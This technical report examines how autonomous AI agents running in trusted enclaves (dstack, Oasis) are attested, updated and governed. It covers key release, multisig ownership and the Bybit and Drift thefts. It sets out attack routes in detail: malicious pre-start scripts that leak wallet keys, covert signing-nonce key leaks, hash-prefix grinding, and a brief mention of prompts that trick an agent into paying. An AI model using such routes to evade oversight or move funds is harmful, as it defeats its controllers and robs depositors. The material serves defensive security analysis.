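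*KNOX* (2026) and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describe systems that produce this kind of signature. Because requesting a new hardware attestation for every answer would be slow, the second system hashes the weights once at start-up and has the hardware attest to a signing key, which it then uses to sign the answers.

dstack's documentation lists OpenRouter among its users, for attested model providers, so TEE_HEE's builders might not have to make the same compromise today. A developer would still have to choose such a provider and program the agent to reject answers that lack a valid attestation.

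With strict checking, each update to the service's server changes the measurement, and the agent stops until somebody approves the new value. If the agent instead accepts every version the service signs, the service can change the model at any time. Either way, the provider can stop the agent by closing the agent's account or, as Hu and colleagues add, by retiring the interface it uses.

### Changes that leave the measurement untouched

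According to Hu and colleagues, current agents run on a fixed model, and their behaviour comes from their instructions, their memory and what they encounter. All three can change after the enclave starts, while the measurement stays the same.

Developers often load **instructions** from a website or a setting so they can edit them without rebuilding the agent. The measurement then covers the web address or the setting's name, but not the text. The example agent's developer could add a line favouring a friend's company on Monday and delete it on Tuesday. To prevent this, he can put the text inside the measured image, or put its hash in the configuration and have the program refuse any other text. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies such a check to the instructions, model and tools before the agent runs, though only in a simulation without signed reports.

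The drawback is that correcting a typo in the instructions needs the same approval as new code. The developer could instead keep the hash of the instructions in a separate contract with its own approvers, who could change the instructions but not the code. The developer would still need to choose these approvers carefully, because changing one sentence of the instructions can redirect the grants.

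Some designs deliberately leave the agent's instructions out of the measurement. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the measurement covers an open-source safety filter, and the developer's private agent is loaded afterwards as a secret input. Users can verify that the filter processed an answer, but the developer can replace the agent without changing the measurement.

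**Fine-tuning**, which means further training of an existing model, produces a new weights file. If the configuration contains the hash of the old one, the new file can't load without approval. Developers can unintentionally bypass this check by using an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that the program applies to the original weights. The adjustments can matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a few hours of fine-tuning entirely removed an open-weight model's safety training. The configuration should therefore include the adapter's hash too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that includes models, adapters and prompts in the identity that an agent attests.

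*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes linking every fine-tuned model cryptographically to the verified model it came from. The link would show the model's ancestry, but someone would still have to test how it behaves. An agent that retrained itself every night would need a new approval each time, unless the approvers approved the training program and its data source and accepted whatever model came out.

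A fixed hash can't work for **memory**, which has to change with every grant. The approvers can instead approve the code that writes to it. The enclave encrypts the memory and stores with each entry a hash of the entry before it, so deleting an old grant breaks the chain. Publishing the latest hash on a blockchain also stops the host from restoring an older copy unnoticed. Omega similarly keeps an encrypted memory and a log that links each output to its inputs, context and rules. These measures require some storage and transaction fees, and somebody has to read the log. They also don't prevent misleading entries that arrive through ordinary applications. The approvers could review the memory every month and reset it to the last version they accepted, but the agent would then lose any record of grants made since.

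**Retrieved documents** raise a similar problem. Suppose the example agent looks up applicants in a register of charities. The developer can copy the register into the enclave and put its hash in the configuration. Running the search there is practical, since Chrapek and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 7% for a complete retrieval system, including its database. However, the copy goes out of date, so it won't include a charity that registered yesterday. The agent could instead accept any version signed by the official who runs the register, but that official can then influence who gets paid. If the agent searches the open web, nobody can approve the pages in advance, and the most the agent can do is log what it read.

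Remeasuring every part before every action would be slow. Bodea and colleagues' system reduces the work by measuring the parts that rarely change, such as the hardware and the base software, only once. It adds a short report on the agent's own files. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead uses attestation to check whether the agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do.

### Weights calculated from the agent's private key

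In August 2026, Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, proposed tying a model to its agent without an enclave. The agent's private key determines the weights of its neural network, through the same HKDF function that turns a root key into wallet keys:

    weights = HKDF(private key, fixed label)

The network is tiny, with 416 weights. It takes in five numbers at each step and produces five. It is recurrent, meaning it carries a small internal state from one step to the next.

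To register the agent, its computer produces a cryptographic proof that the public key and a hash of the weights both come from the same private key. The proof doesn't reveal the private key or the weights. A program on the Solana blockchain checks the proof and stores the hash. At every later step, the computer proves that it ran the network correctly on weights with a certain hash, and the agent signs the resulting state. The Solana program rejects the step if the hash differs from the stored one.

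Suzuki ran an agent for 166 steps over 2.36 days on Solana's devnet, a test network whose coins have no value. The network rejected none of the steps, and the agent continued from its last recorded state after two software restarts. In a separate test, the Solana program rejected a step computed with substituted weights. Each proof took about 39 seconds on one GPU. Two agents with different keys behaved differently on the same inputs, while two copies with the same key behaved identically.

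The designer ran these tests, wrote the attacks and held the keys. The agent's inputs in the long test run were a preset sequence of numbers. Its private key was stored unencrypted on a single computer, so anyone who broke into that computer could have copied the key and acted as the agent.

The method can't produce a useful language model. Weights calculated from a key are effectively random numbers, and Suzuki never trained the network. Training adjusts the weights to fit data, and after the first adjustment the key no longer produces the weights in use. Searching for a key that happens to produce a trained model is hopeless. An extension lets the agent switch to new weights calculated from the same key, a counter and a value that the agent has signed, but those are effectively random too.

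The proofs would also take much more computation. Suzuki expects the work of proving a step to grow roughly in proportion to the network's arithmetic, and a model with 7 billion weights has about 17 million times as many weights as this one.

The check at each step only compares a hash with the one stored at registration, so the weights don't have to come from a key. It would work equally well for a trained model if the proofs took little enough computation. For agents built on language models, Suzuki suggests recording a signed history of prompts and memory entries instead, which could continue even if the model behind the agent changed. Whoever holds the key could sign a false history, so the key would still need protection, for example in an enclave.

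## Releasing keys only to approved code

Suppose the example agent rejects every applicant whose name contains an accent, and the developer has written a fix. The fixed program needs the old private key because the $10 million is held at the old address. In dstack, the KMS determines whether to release the key by checking whether the new code's measurement is on the list of approved code in a governance contract. The contract's owner is the address that can change this list.

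### One update, from source code to key

All the applications that a KMS serves share one contract, which *Dstack* calls KmsAuth, and each application also has its own contract, called AppAuth. Later documentation mostly calls them DstackKms and DstackApp.

| Contract | Who uses it | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| DstackKms (KmsAuth) | Every application of one KMS | Approved operating-system images and approved KMS code |
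| DstackApp (AppAuth) | One application | Approved application code and approved machines |

The fix reaches the example agent in eight steps:

1. The developer publishes the new source code and builds it into a container image, a package with the program and the libraries it needs.
2. He writes the image's hash into a configuration file called app-compose.json. The hash of that file, the compose hash, begins 2d84. The old version's began 7f3a.
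3. The approvers build the source code themselves and check that they also get 2d84.
4. The owner of the agent's DstackApp contract sends a transaction that adds 2d84 to the list.
5. The host starts a virtual machine with the new version, and the start-up software records what it loads.
6. The virtual machine requests an attestation from the processor and sends it to the KMS.
7. The KMS checks the signature against Intel's root certificate. It then reads from the blockchain whether the operating system, the compose hash and the machine are all on the lists.
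8. If they are, the KMS calculates the agent's keys and sends them over an encrypted connection. The connection's public key was in the attestation's free data field, so the host can pass the keys along but can't read them.

If the host starts the new version before step 4, the KMS won't send the keys and the agent can't pay anyone. Phala says its own servers never send transactions to an application's contract, so an attacker who took them over couldn't approve code. Anyone can check this for a given application, because the blockchain shows which address sent each transaction.

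Adding 2d84 to the list doesn't remove 7f3a. Until the owner removes it in a separate transaction, the host can restart the old version, and the KMS will give it the key. That does little harm if the old version only mishandles accents, but if the update closed a security hole, the host could reopen it. Removing 7f3a only stops future key deliveries, so an enclave that is already running keeps its key.

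Moving an agent to another machine can also require approval, even if the code stays the same, because Phala derives each machine's ID from an identifier in its processor. If a machine fails and the spare isn't on the approved list, the agent stays down until the owner approves the spare. The owner can prevent this by listing spare machines in advance or setting the contract to accept any machine.

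### What the measurements cover

In Intel TDX, five registers hold the measurements of a virtual machine. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) and *Dstack* describe what dstack records in them:

| Register | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The firmware, the first software to run |
| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware, such as processors and memory |
| RTMR1 | The kernel, the core of the operating system |
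| RTMR2 | The rest of the operating system's files |
| RTMR3 | The application, including its ID and compose hash |

The hardware fixes MRTD at launch. Software can add entries to the other four by a simple rule:

    new value = hash(old value, entry)

Software can't remove an entry, because that would mean reversing the hash. Each layer records the next before starting it, so the firmware records the kernel, and the operating system records the application. An entry is therefore only as reliable as the software that wrote it. A malicious operating system could write 7f3a into RTMR3 and run something else, so the KMS also checks the operating system.

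The compose hash covers the whole configuration file, including the application's name, the names of the settings it may read, whether its logs are public, and any script that runs before the application starts. Changing any of these requires a new approval.

Phala claims that nobody can run a new image under an old approved hash. zkSecurity found an exception: if a configuration identifies an image by a label such as "latest" instead of by its hash, anyone who can write to the image store can replace the image without changing the compose hash. zkSecurity advised having the software reject configurations that lack image hashes. Phala agreed to state in its documentation that image hashes are mandatory for production, but documentation doesn't enforce this, so a depositor should still check for the hashes herself.

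The host can also replace encrypted settings, even though it can't read them. zkSecurity noted that anyone can obtain the application's public encryption key and encrypt different values with it. If the example agent reads its instructions from a setting, the host could supply its own instructions without changing any measurement. Phala responded with a security guide and plans for built-in authentication. Until that authentication exists, the developer can sign the settings and have the program check the signature.

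### Connecting the hash to the source code

An attestation identifies the files that run, but it doesn't show that they came from the published source code. The developer could publish an honest program and deploy one with a hidden payout. A reproducible build prevents this, because anyone who builds the same source code gets exactly the same files and therefore the same hash.

Reproducible builds take work because two ordinary builds of the same program may contain different dates or library versions. *Dstack* proposes building the program inside an enclave as an easier alternative. The enclave downloads a stated version of the source code, builds it, and includes a hash of the result in its attestation. The depositor can then check where the files came from without having to reproduce them on her own computer. She still has to trust the compiler and any downloaded libraries, and *Verifying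 TEE Applications* stresses that this kind of build guarantees nothing about the quality of the code.

The descriptions of dstack differ on how Phala builds the KMS. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, which describes an earlier design, requires a reproducible build. One passage of *Dstack* does too, but a later table lists the KMS as built inside an enclave and only the operating system as reproducible. A depositor who wants to check the KMS needs to know which build method was used for the current version.

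### Copying or splitting the root key

The machines that run the KMS go through a similar check. According to *Dstack*, the first machine generates the root key at random. Another machine can join only after someone registers it in the shared contract and the first machine checks its attestation.

Each machine may hold a full copy of the root key or only a share of it. Shares come from Shamir's secret sharing. To let any three machines reconstruct a root key S, the method picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives machine number x the value

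    f(x) = S + a·x + b·x²

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Three shares determine the curve, and its value at zero is S. Two shares fit a curve through every possible value of S, so they reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the KMS has five machines, and over some period each has a 1% chance of a break-in and a 1% chance of permanent failure. If the chances are independent, the outcomes are:

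| | Attacker gets the root key | The root key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Five full copies | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any three of five shares | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

The five machines aren't independent in practice, because they all run the same KMS code and may use the same model of processor, so one hardware flaw or malicious KMS update could affect all of them.

*TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, a design posted on the Flashbots forum, lets administrators hold some of the shares so they can recover the master secret if every machine shuts down. According to the post, administrators could also combine their shares privately and possibly reach the applications' secrets. Without such shares, a shutdown of every machine would destroy the master secret, and nobody could move the example agent's $10 million.

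### How Oasis and cloud services do it

Oasis, a blockchain with its own enclave framework called ROFL, also stores a policy for each application on the blockchain. Its source code defines the policy as a list of permitted enclave identities and rules about attestations, endorsements, fees and how far ahead an application can register. According to *demo rofl*, a sample project, the application's administrator updates the policy with a single command after a new build. That administrator has the same role as the owner of a DstackApp contract.

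Oasis describes a policy document for its key manager, the equivalent of the KMS, that lists which enclaves may request keys and which may copy the master secret. The key manager accepts the document only if enough authorised signers have signed it. Its code fixes who they are and how many must sign, so changing the signers means changing the code. In dstack's current contracts, the owner can name a new owner, who takes over by accepting, without any change to the code.

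The signers are still just as powerful, because a new version of the key manager needs the master secret and they decide which version may copy it. If enough signers agree, they could approve a version that leaks the secret or replaces them with other signers. Oasis' *signing key manager policy* also requires each policy to have a higher serial number than the last, which should prevent anyone from bringing back an old one.

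Cloud services such as Amazon's key service can apply the same kind of condition without a blockchain. With Amazon's service, the approved measurements are stored in a customer's cloud account, so a depositor who has no access to that account has to trust the owner about what the rule is and whether it has changed. Sui, another blockchain, documents a combination of tools that encrypts a secret so that only an Amazon enclave with given measurements can decrypt it.

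### Whoever approves code can take the key

Suppose the owner of the example agent's DstackApp contract wants to steal the treasury. The configuration file can contain a script that runs before the application, so he doesn't need to write a new agent. He can:

1. add a short script that requests the wallet key and prints it;
2. calculate the new compose hash and add it to the contract's list;
3. start this version on an approved machine;
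4. wait for the KMS to deliver the key, and read it from the output.

The KMS works as designed when it releases a key to code with a genuine attestation and a hash on the approved list, but nothing in the process checks what that code does with the key. Authority to update the code therefore amounts to possession of the key. If a group has to approve updates, any part of the group large enough to approve one effectively holds the key. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* warns that signers who reach the required number can get keys delivered to malicious code.

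zkSecurity found a version of this attack that needed no approval at all. In the test setup that dstack's instructions described, the KMS came without an update policy and gave an application its original keys whatever the compose hash was. A malicious host could add a script to the configuration, and the script would run with full administrator rights and could send out the keys. In that setup the host had update authority, although nobody had meant to give it any. Phala responded by extending the documentation. A developer who copies a test setup into production could still make the same mistake.

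Update authority differs from a private key in some ways that help depositors. Using it leaves a public record, because the new hash appears on the blockchain before the KMS releases any keys to the new code. Its holder can also transfer it to a group or give it up. But a hash doesn't show what the code does, and the theft may take only as long as starting a virtual machine. Removing the hash afterwards doesn't help, because the thief already has a copy of the key.

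Reviewers may also miss a leak that never prints anything. An Ethereum signature contains two numbers, r and s, and the signing program uses a secret random number k. If z is the hash of the transaction and d is the private key, then, modulo a fixed large number,

    s = (z + r·d) / k
    d = (s·k − z) / r

Because r, s and z are public, anyone who knows k can calculate the private key. A malicious version of the agent could choose k by a rule that only its author knows. It would still pay grants correctly, but its author could calculate the private key from any one payment. A reviewer has to read the signing code, including the libraries it uses, to find that rule.

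The same reasoning limits what suppliers can promise. Oasis' *Multichain Wallet Control for Agents* says that an agent in its framework can be provably in control of its private keys. That holds for the code running today, but it doesn't rule out an administrator approving different code later.

### Control through the KMS or the operating system

Even if the example agent's own contract has an honest owner, others may be able to get the key. Phala operates one shared KMS contract on each blockchain it supports. It also writes that there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle". That is true of application code, but the shared contract also lists the approved operating systems. Whoever owns it can do at least three things:

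- Approve a dishonest operating system. It could record the approved hash 2d84 in RTMR3, run a different program and receive the agent's key. This requires one of the agent's approved machines, unless the agent accepts any machine.
- Approve dishonest KMS code. A KMS machine running it could leak the root key, and with it every application's keys, or its share of the root key.
- Replace the contract's rules, if the contract is upgradeable.

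The depositors of the example agent may have no say in this. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes an even more centralised arrangement, in which DstackKms also holds the list of approved application measurements, so the owner of that shared contract could approve new code for the agent directly.

A developer can avoid depending on a shared contract by running a separate KMS, but somebody then has to keep the KMS machines running. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* explains how to deploy a new DstackKms contract and choose its owner. If the same group owns both contracts, depositors have only one group to investigate.

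An attacker might also feed the KMS false data without changing any contract. The KMS reads the blockchain through a data provider, and Phala warns that a malicious provider could falsely report a measurement as approved. This attack may be harder to notice than a malicious approval, because the measurement never appears on the real blockchain. Phala recommends querying several independent providers.

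### What outsiders have tested

*Dstack* comes from the people who sell the system. Its abstract mentions an evaluation, but the paper reports no measurements. It contains a design, an example of how to verify an application, and a discussion of threats. The example assumes that the KMS, the operating system and the governance contracts work correctly, and it leaves out attacks on the hardware.

zkSecurity's audit provides better evidence, though only for some of the parts. Two consultants carried it out from 26 May to 13 June 2025. Their most serious finding was that Phala had built the firmware in a configuration that trusted the host's virtual-machine software, the very software that an enclave is supposed to shut out. Phala changed the configuration. The consultants recommended further audits of the KMS and of the library that checks attestations, since they had not fully covered either.

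About seven months later, an outside researcher found a critical flaw in that library. A *quoting enclave*, a small program that Intel supplies, adds the final signature to an attestation. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Dcap-Qvl package* (2026), the library downloaded the data that identifies the genuine quoting enclave but didn't verify it, so it could have accepted an attestation signed by an unauthorised enclave. An attacker who could exploit this against a KMS might have obtained the example agent's key by falsely claiming to run 2d84.

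Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) reports that the company has fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone exploited it. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since *Dstack* reports that ordinary monitoring may not detect a compromised enclave. The update also made the checking software reject outdated processor firmware by default. Earlier versions reported the firmware's status and left the decision to the developer.

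Another flaw affected data that applications write to disk. The host supplies the disk, and an attacker could prepare one that opened with any password and stored everything unencrypted, according to *CVE-2025-59054* in INCIBE's Spanish vulnerability database. Even if the KMS delivered the correct disk key to the approved version of the example agent, the host could still read the agent's memory of past grants. dstack version 0.5.4 fixed this in 2025.

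No independent audit of the KMS or the governance contracts appears to be public. dstack's developers have used automated tools to check properties of the contracts, for example that only the owner can add a hash. These checks don't show whether the KMS reads and applies the contracts' rules correctly.

### An outsider's checklist

A depositor can investigate most of this before sending money. Lit Protocol, a key-management project that runs a service called Chipotle on dstack, gives the contract addresses and some of the commands in Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS*. For the example agent, she should:

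1. **Reproduce the build.** She builds the published source code and compares the image's hash with the one in the configuration file. A difference may mean that the developer deployed something other than what he published.
2. **Compare the compose hash.** She calculates it from the configuration file and looks it up in the DstackApp contract. This catches an altered configuration. She also checks that the file identifies every image by its hash, so that nobody can replace one later.
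3. **Verify the attestation.** She sends the agent a random number and checks that the signed reply contains it, along with the expected measurements and up-to-date firmware. This catches an old attestation or a server that only pretends to run the approved code.
4. **Read the contract's owner.** She first checks that the agent's application ID is the address of the contract she is reading, in case the developer has shown her a lookalike. The owner field then reveals whether, for instance, the developer has kept update authority for himself.
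5. **Follow the owner to its signers.** If the owner is a multisig, she looks up how many signatures it needs and who the signers are. This catches a group that is really one person with several keys, or several employees of one company.
6. **Look for an upgradeable proxy.** A proxy is a contract that keeps its address and data but takes its rules from a second contract, which its owner may be able to replace. This catches an owner who follows today's rules and can rewrite them tomorrow.

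She should repeat steps 4 to 6 for the shared KMS contract, and check its lists of operating systems and KMS code as well.

Some of these steps are easy to get wrong. In the quick check in Lit Protocol's guide, the user asks the service for its compose hash and looks it up in the contract. A fake server could answer with any approved hash, so this check doesn't replace step 3, and Lit links to a fuller procedure. The guide also shows how to read the owner of Lit's own contract, but its three checks don't include the owner of the shared contract.

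Step 5 takes some judgement. Lit describes its owner as a multisig "of Lit signers" and says that no single party, including Lit, can change the list alone. But if all the signers work for Lit, the company can change the list whenever enough of them agree. The blockchain shows the signers' addresses and which of them approved each change, but she may need other evidence to learn who they are and whether they are independent.

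For step 6, Phala confirms that DstackKms is an upgradeable proxy. Each DstackApp contract that DstackKms creates is also a proxy, and its owner can call disableUpgrades to permanently give up the power to replace the contract's rules. The owner can still approve new application code after that, and so could still take the key.

Finally, she should read the history of both contracts. The agent's key stays the same through updates, so any version that was ever approved could have exported it, even if the owner has since removed that version's hash. The blockchain records every hash added or removed. Unless she can get the source code for every old hash, she can't rule out that somebody already has the key.

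## Control by one key, by several, or by no one

The owner field of the example agent's DstackApp contract holds a single blockchain address. One person's private key, a multisig or a contract that delays every change may control that address. If the developer has given up ownership, no one controls it. Whoever controls the address can approve code that takes the agent's key, so the safety of the $10 million depends on which of these arrangements is in place.

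### One key

According to Phala, a new DstackApp contract belongs to the wallet that created it, so a developer who keeps this default has sole control. The developer can update the agent in seconds with one command. If the agent starts paying the wrong people, the developer can ship a fix without waiting for anyone else to approve it. The blockchain also records which address approved each version, so depositors who know whose address it is know who is responsible.

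A thief needs only that one key to empty the treasury. Phala's command-line tool signs with a private key that the developer supplies as an option, so a copy may remain in the developer's terminal history or on a build server. A thief who finds the copy can approve a version that prints the agent's key, add his own machine to the approved list and take the funds the same day.

If the developer loses the key, or dies without leaving a copy, nobody can approve new code. The agent keeps running the current version, and the depositors may not find out until the code needs a repair.

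A robber, a court or an employer can also force one person to sign. Hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and sign with it, don't prevent this because the victim unlocks the device himself.

Finally, the developer may be dishonest, or become so once the treasury reaches $10 million. He could also sell his private key. The owner field would show the same address after the sale, so no depositor would notice.

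A single key is reasonable if the agent manages only the developer's own money, since the developer has nobody to cheat. It also suits testing, and Phala advises developers to keep a test copy of the agent under a single key even after the live agent has moved to a multisig.

### No owner

A developer can also give up the power to update. Many contracts have a function for this, usually called renounceOwnership, which sets the owner to an empty address. After that, only the code the depositor has already read can get the key through the agent's own contract. She doesn't have to watch for new hashes, and there is no owner for a thief to rob or bribe.

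The developer has to prepare carefully because he can't correct the contract after renouncing control of it. Any version the contract ever approved could have leaked the key, so the cleanest approach is to deploy the final version under a new DstackApp contract and have depositors send money only after he has renounced control. He also has to list enough spare machines, because the agent will stop when the last one fails. He could let the contract accept any machine, but then an attacker could run the agent on a computer he has physical access to and try to break its hardware protections.

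If no one can update the agent, any fault in its final version is permanent. If that version rejects applicants whose names contain an accent, it will always reject them. Someone who finds a wording that reliably tricks the model into paying can collect $50,000 a day for 200 days. The depositors could watch every payment, but they could stop the losses only if the code already let them withdraw.

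Reading the code carefully beforehand reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The critical flaw in dstack's attestation library came to light about seven months after zkSecurity's audit. An agent can also break even if its own code has no flaws, for instance if it depends on a rented model and the provider retires the interface.

An agent without an owner still depends on the owner of the shared KMS contract, who can approve a new operating system, even a malicious one. To remove this dependence, the developer would have to run a separate KMS and renounce ownership of its contract too, but then nobody could approve a repaired operating system or KMS.

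A compromise is to keep update authority for the first year, when the developer expects to find most of the faults, and then renounce it. During that year, depositors bear all the risks posed by whoever holds that authority.

### Approving an update with a multisig

A multisig lets a group repair the agent without letting any member do so alone. Safe is a widely used multisig contract, and its makers also run a website where signers can view and approve transactions. To use Safe, the developer transfers ownership of the DstackApp contract to the Safe's address, and the developer's own key can then no longer approve code.

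Phala's *Multisig Governance* warns that if the developer transfers ownership to a mistyped address, or to a contract that can't send the right commands, nobody will ever be able to update the agent. It recommends rehearsing the transfer on a throwaway contract. In dstack's current contracts, the new owner has to accept the transfer, so a mistyped address should leave the old owner in place, but older contracts may lack this step.

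Phala calls its procedure for updates "prepare, approve, commit". If the example agent's developer wants to ship the fix for accented names, whose hash begins 2d84, the group goes through five steps:

1. **Proposal.** The developer submits the new configuration to Phala's cloud service. The service calculates the hash and issues a one-time code, valid for 14 days, for finishing the update.
2. **Independent check.** Each signer builds the published source code, calculates the hash and reads what has changed since the last version.
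3. **Signatures.** One signer creates a transaction that adds 2d84 to the DstackApp contract's list, and the others sign it.
4. **Execution.** Once enough of them have signed, someone sends the transaction to the blockchain, and 2d84 joins the list.
5. **Commit.** The developer gives the one-time code to Phala's service. The service confirms that 2d84 is on the list and restarts the agent with the new version.

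The old version keeps running until the last step. Phala estimates that the whole process takes minutes to hours, but that can only cover collecting the signatures, since reading a change to the payment code properly may take a day.

If someone edits the configuration after the proposal, the service refuses to finish the update, and the developer has to start again with a new hash. The host could still start the version with the old hash, and the KMS would give it the agent's key. Phala calls the leftover hash harmless because nobody uses it, but the signers should remove it if they had a reason to abandon that version.

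The software doesn't enforce the independent check. Safe accepts any hash, and a signer who copies the hash from the developer's message has confirmed only what the developer sent. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* tells its signers to confirm that the hash comes from a reviewed version of the code, recalculate it themselves, and make sure someone has reviewed the changes from the version in use. The blockchain records their signatures but not whether they followed these steps.

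Signers also have to compare the whole hash, because an attacker can keep changing something unimportant in a malicious configuration, such as the application's name, until its hash also begins with 2d84. That takes about 65,000 attempts on average, which a laptop can do in a moment. Matching the first four and last four characters takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which is still feasible on an ordinary computer.

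Even a full match does not cover the values of encrypted settings. If the agent reads its instructions from an encrypted setting, the signers may never see new instructions that arrive with the update.

### How many signers, and how many signatures

Suppose each signer has a 5% chance each year of having their key stolen, and a separate 5% chance of losing it. Suppose also that what happens to one signer has no effect on the others. If an update needs k of n signatures, a thief has to steal k keys. The group loses control once it has lost n − k + 1 keys, because fewer than k are left. The chance that at least m of n keys fail is

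    P = sum over j from m to n of C(n, j) · 0.05^j · 0.95^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j keys out of n. For a 2-of-3 multisig, a thief has to steal any two keys or all three:

    P = 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

The last column of the table adds a 1% yearly chance that an attacker deceives all the signers at once into approving malicious code.

| Signatures needed | Theft of control | Loss of control | Theft, or deception of all signers |
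|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 0.05% | 2.39% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.00% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.009% | 0.22% | 1.01% |

Requiring four of five signatures instead of three makes theft much harder, but the group then loses control if it loses two keys. Depositors may accept that risk, since losing control only ends the updates, while they can lose everything they deposited to theft. Adding a sixth signer and still requiring four signatures reduces the chance of losing control to a tenth of what it was.

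For production, Phala recommends five to seven signers and an approval threshold of at least two thirds, which means four of five signers. However, its multisig guide gives three of five as an example. Lit requires two of four keys and controls all four, so the company can approve code by itself.

These figures are yearly and assume that the group replaces stolen and lost keys every year. Otherwise, a thief can keep each stolen key until they have enough. If nobody replaces any keys for five years, each one has a 23% chance of having been stolen, and the chance that a thief has three of five rises to 8%, compared with about 0.6% with yearly replacement. Phala advises groups to check periodically that every signer still has access. This reveals lost keys but not stolen ones, because a stolen key still works for its owner.

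If one deception can fool all the signers, it accounts for most of the risk. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes theft of the keys almost 40 times less likely, but the total risk falls only from 1.11% to 1.00%. For the $10 million treasury, a 3-of-5 multisig would have an expected loss of about $111,000 a year, $100,000 of it from deception. Halving the chance of deception would cut the total risk to 0.62%, and adding signers could not achieve that if the same trick worked on all of them.

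The 5% and the 1% are invented, but thieves have used this kind of deception for some of the largest thefts on record.

### What Bybit's signers saw and what they approved

On 21 February 2025, thieves took assets worth more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a North Korean group. Bybit kept the ether in a Safe wallet that needed three signatures. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of the six signers, presumably all Bybit staff, provided valid ones.

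Those signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, and Safe's website showed them one. They actually approved a command that gave the thieves control of the wallet's contract. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how this worked:

1. The thieves altered a script on Safe's website. It behaved normally unless someone was about to sign for Bybit's wallet.
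2. When a Bybit signer went to approve the transfer, the script saved a copy of it and sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet for signing.
3. After the signature, the script put the original transfer back, so the next signer would also see a routine payment.
4. Once they had three signatures, the thieves sent the malicious transaction to the blockchain themselves. Safe's contract checks the signatures but doesn't care who submits them.
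5. The transaction changed the address from which the wallet's contract takes its rules. The new rules let the thieves withdraw everything.

A Safe is a proxy, like the DstackApp contracts, and the thieves replaced the contract behind it. Curvegrid reports that they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or under three minutes.

The signers might have caught the change on their own devices, but the details were hard to read. The malicious command was named "transfer" and appeared to send zero tokens. The most important clue was one digit, a 1 instead of a 0, which made the wallet run outside code with the wallet's own powers. Bybit had used the same setting for a legitimate transfer in January, so a signer who noticed it might still have approved. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers didn't check the full details on the hardware device. Rivas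 and colleagues used the altered script and public records, not screen recordings, to work out what the signers probably saw.

The evidence about where the attack came from is stronger. The security firm Sygnia traced the script to Safe's cloud storage and found no break-in at Bybit, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. DL News reports that another firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions. Safe had reason to dispute this, but it also said that the attack started with a Safe developer's laptop, in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

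Requiring all six signatures would probably not have prevented the theft from Bybit, since the altered page could have shown all six signers the same false transfer. The company is still trying to recover the money. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea and that a US court had frozen stolen assets.

The same trick would work on the example agent's signers. Their screens could show 2d84 while their wallets signed a different hash, or a transfer of the DstackApp contract to the thief.

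### Deceiving signers one at a time

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Any two of Drift's five signers could change anything on the platform, with no delay. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the thieves did this without stealing any signer's key. They tricked two signers, probably through phishing or misleading requests, into approving transactions that gave them control of the platform.

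An approval on Solana normally expires within minutes. The thieves used a kind of transaction that stays valid indefinitely, which let them collect the signatures in advance and choose when to use them. Drift changed the group's membership on 27 March, which made the signatures the thieves already had useless, but they seem to have obtained new ones within three days. After taking control, they made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

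BlockSec published its analysis two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full account. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026), Drift confirmed that the attacker used this kind of transaction to quickly take over the signers' powers.

A higher threshold might have helped Drift, because the thieves would have had to deceive four people instead of two. It would have added little at Bybit, where all the signers relied on the same altered page. These two thefts can't show how often multisigs fail, because this report has no count of the multisigs that were never robbed.

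For the example agent, the signers should also give their approvals an expiry date, so that nobody can save one for later. Phala suggests 7 to 14 days.

### Choosing signers who don't fail together

Adding signers helps only if they don't all depend on the same things. The table lists some that signers often share.

| What they share | How they could fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
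| An employer | A manager orders all of them to sign | Choose signers from at least three organisations |
| The website that shows the transaction | An altered page deceives everyone | Have some signers check it with different software on another computer |
| A model of hardware wallet | One flaw exposes every key | Buy wallets from different makers |
| The source of the hash | Everyone copies it from the developer's message | Have each signer calculate it |
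| A code reviewer | Everyone relies on one person's reading | Have at least two signers read the code independently |
| A place for backups | One fire or burglary affects every key | Store the backups in different cities |

Phala recommends signers from at least two organisations. In a 4-of-6 multisig, where four of the six signers must approve, two organisations may not be enough to prevent one from approving or blocking updates alone. If one organisation supplies four signers, it can approve anything by itself. If each supplies three, neither can approve code alone, but either can block a repair by refusing to sign. With two signers from each of three organisations, no single organisation can approve or block an update, though any two together can approve one.

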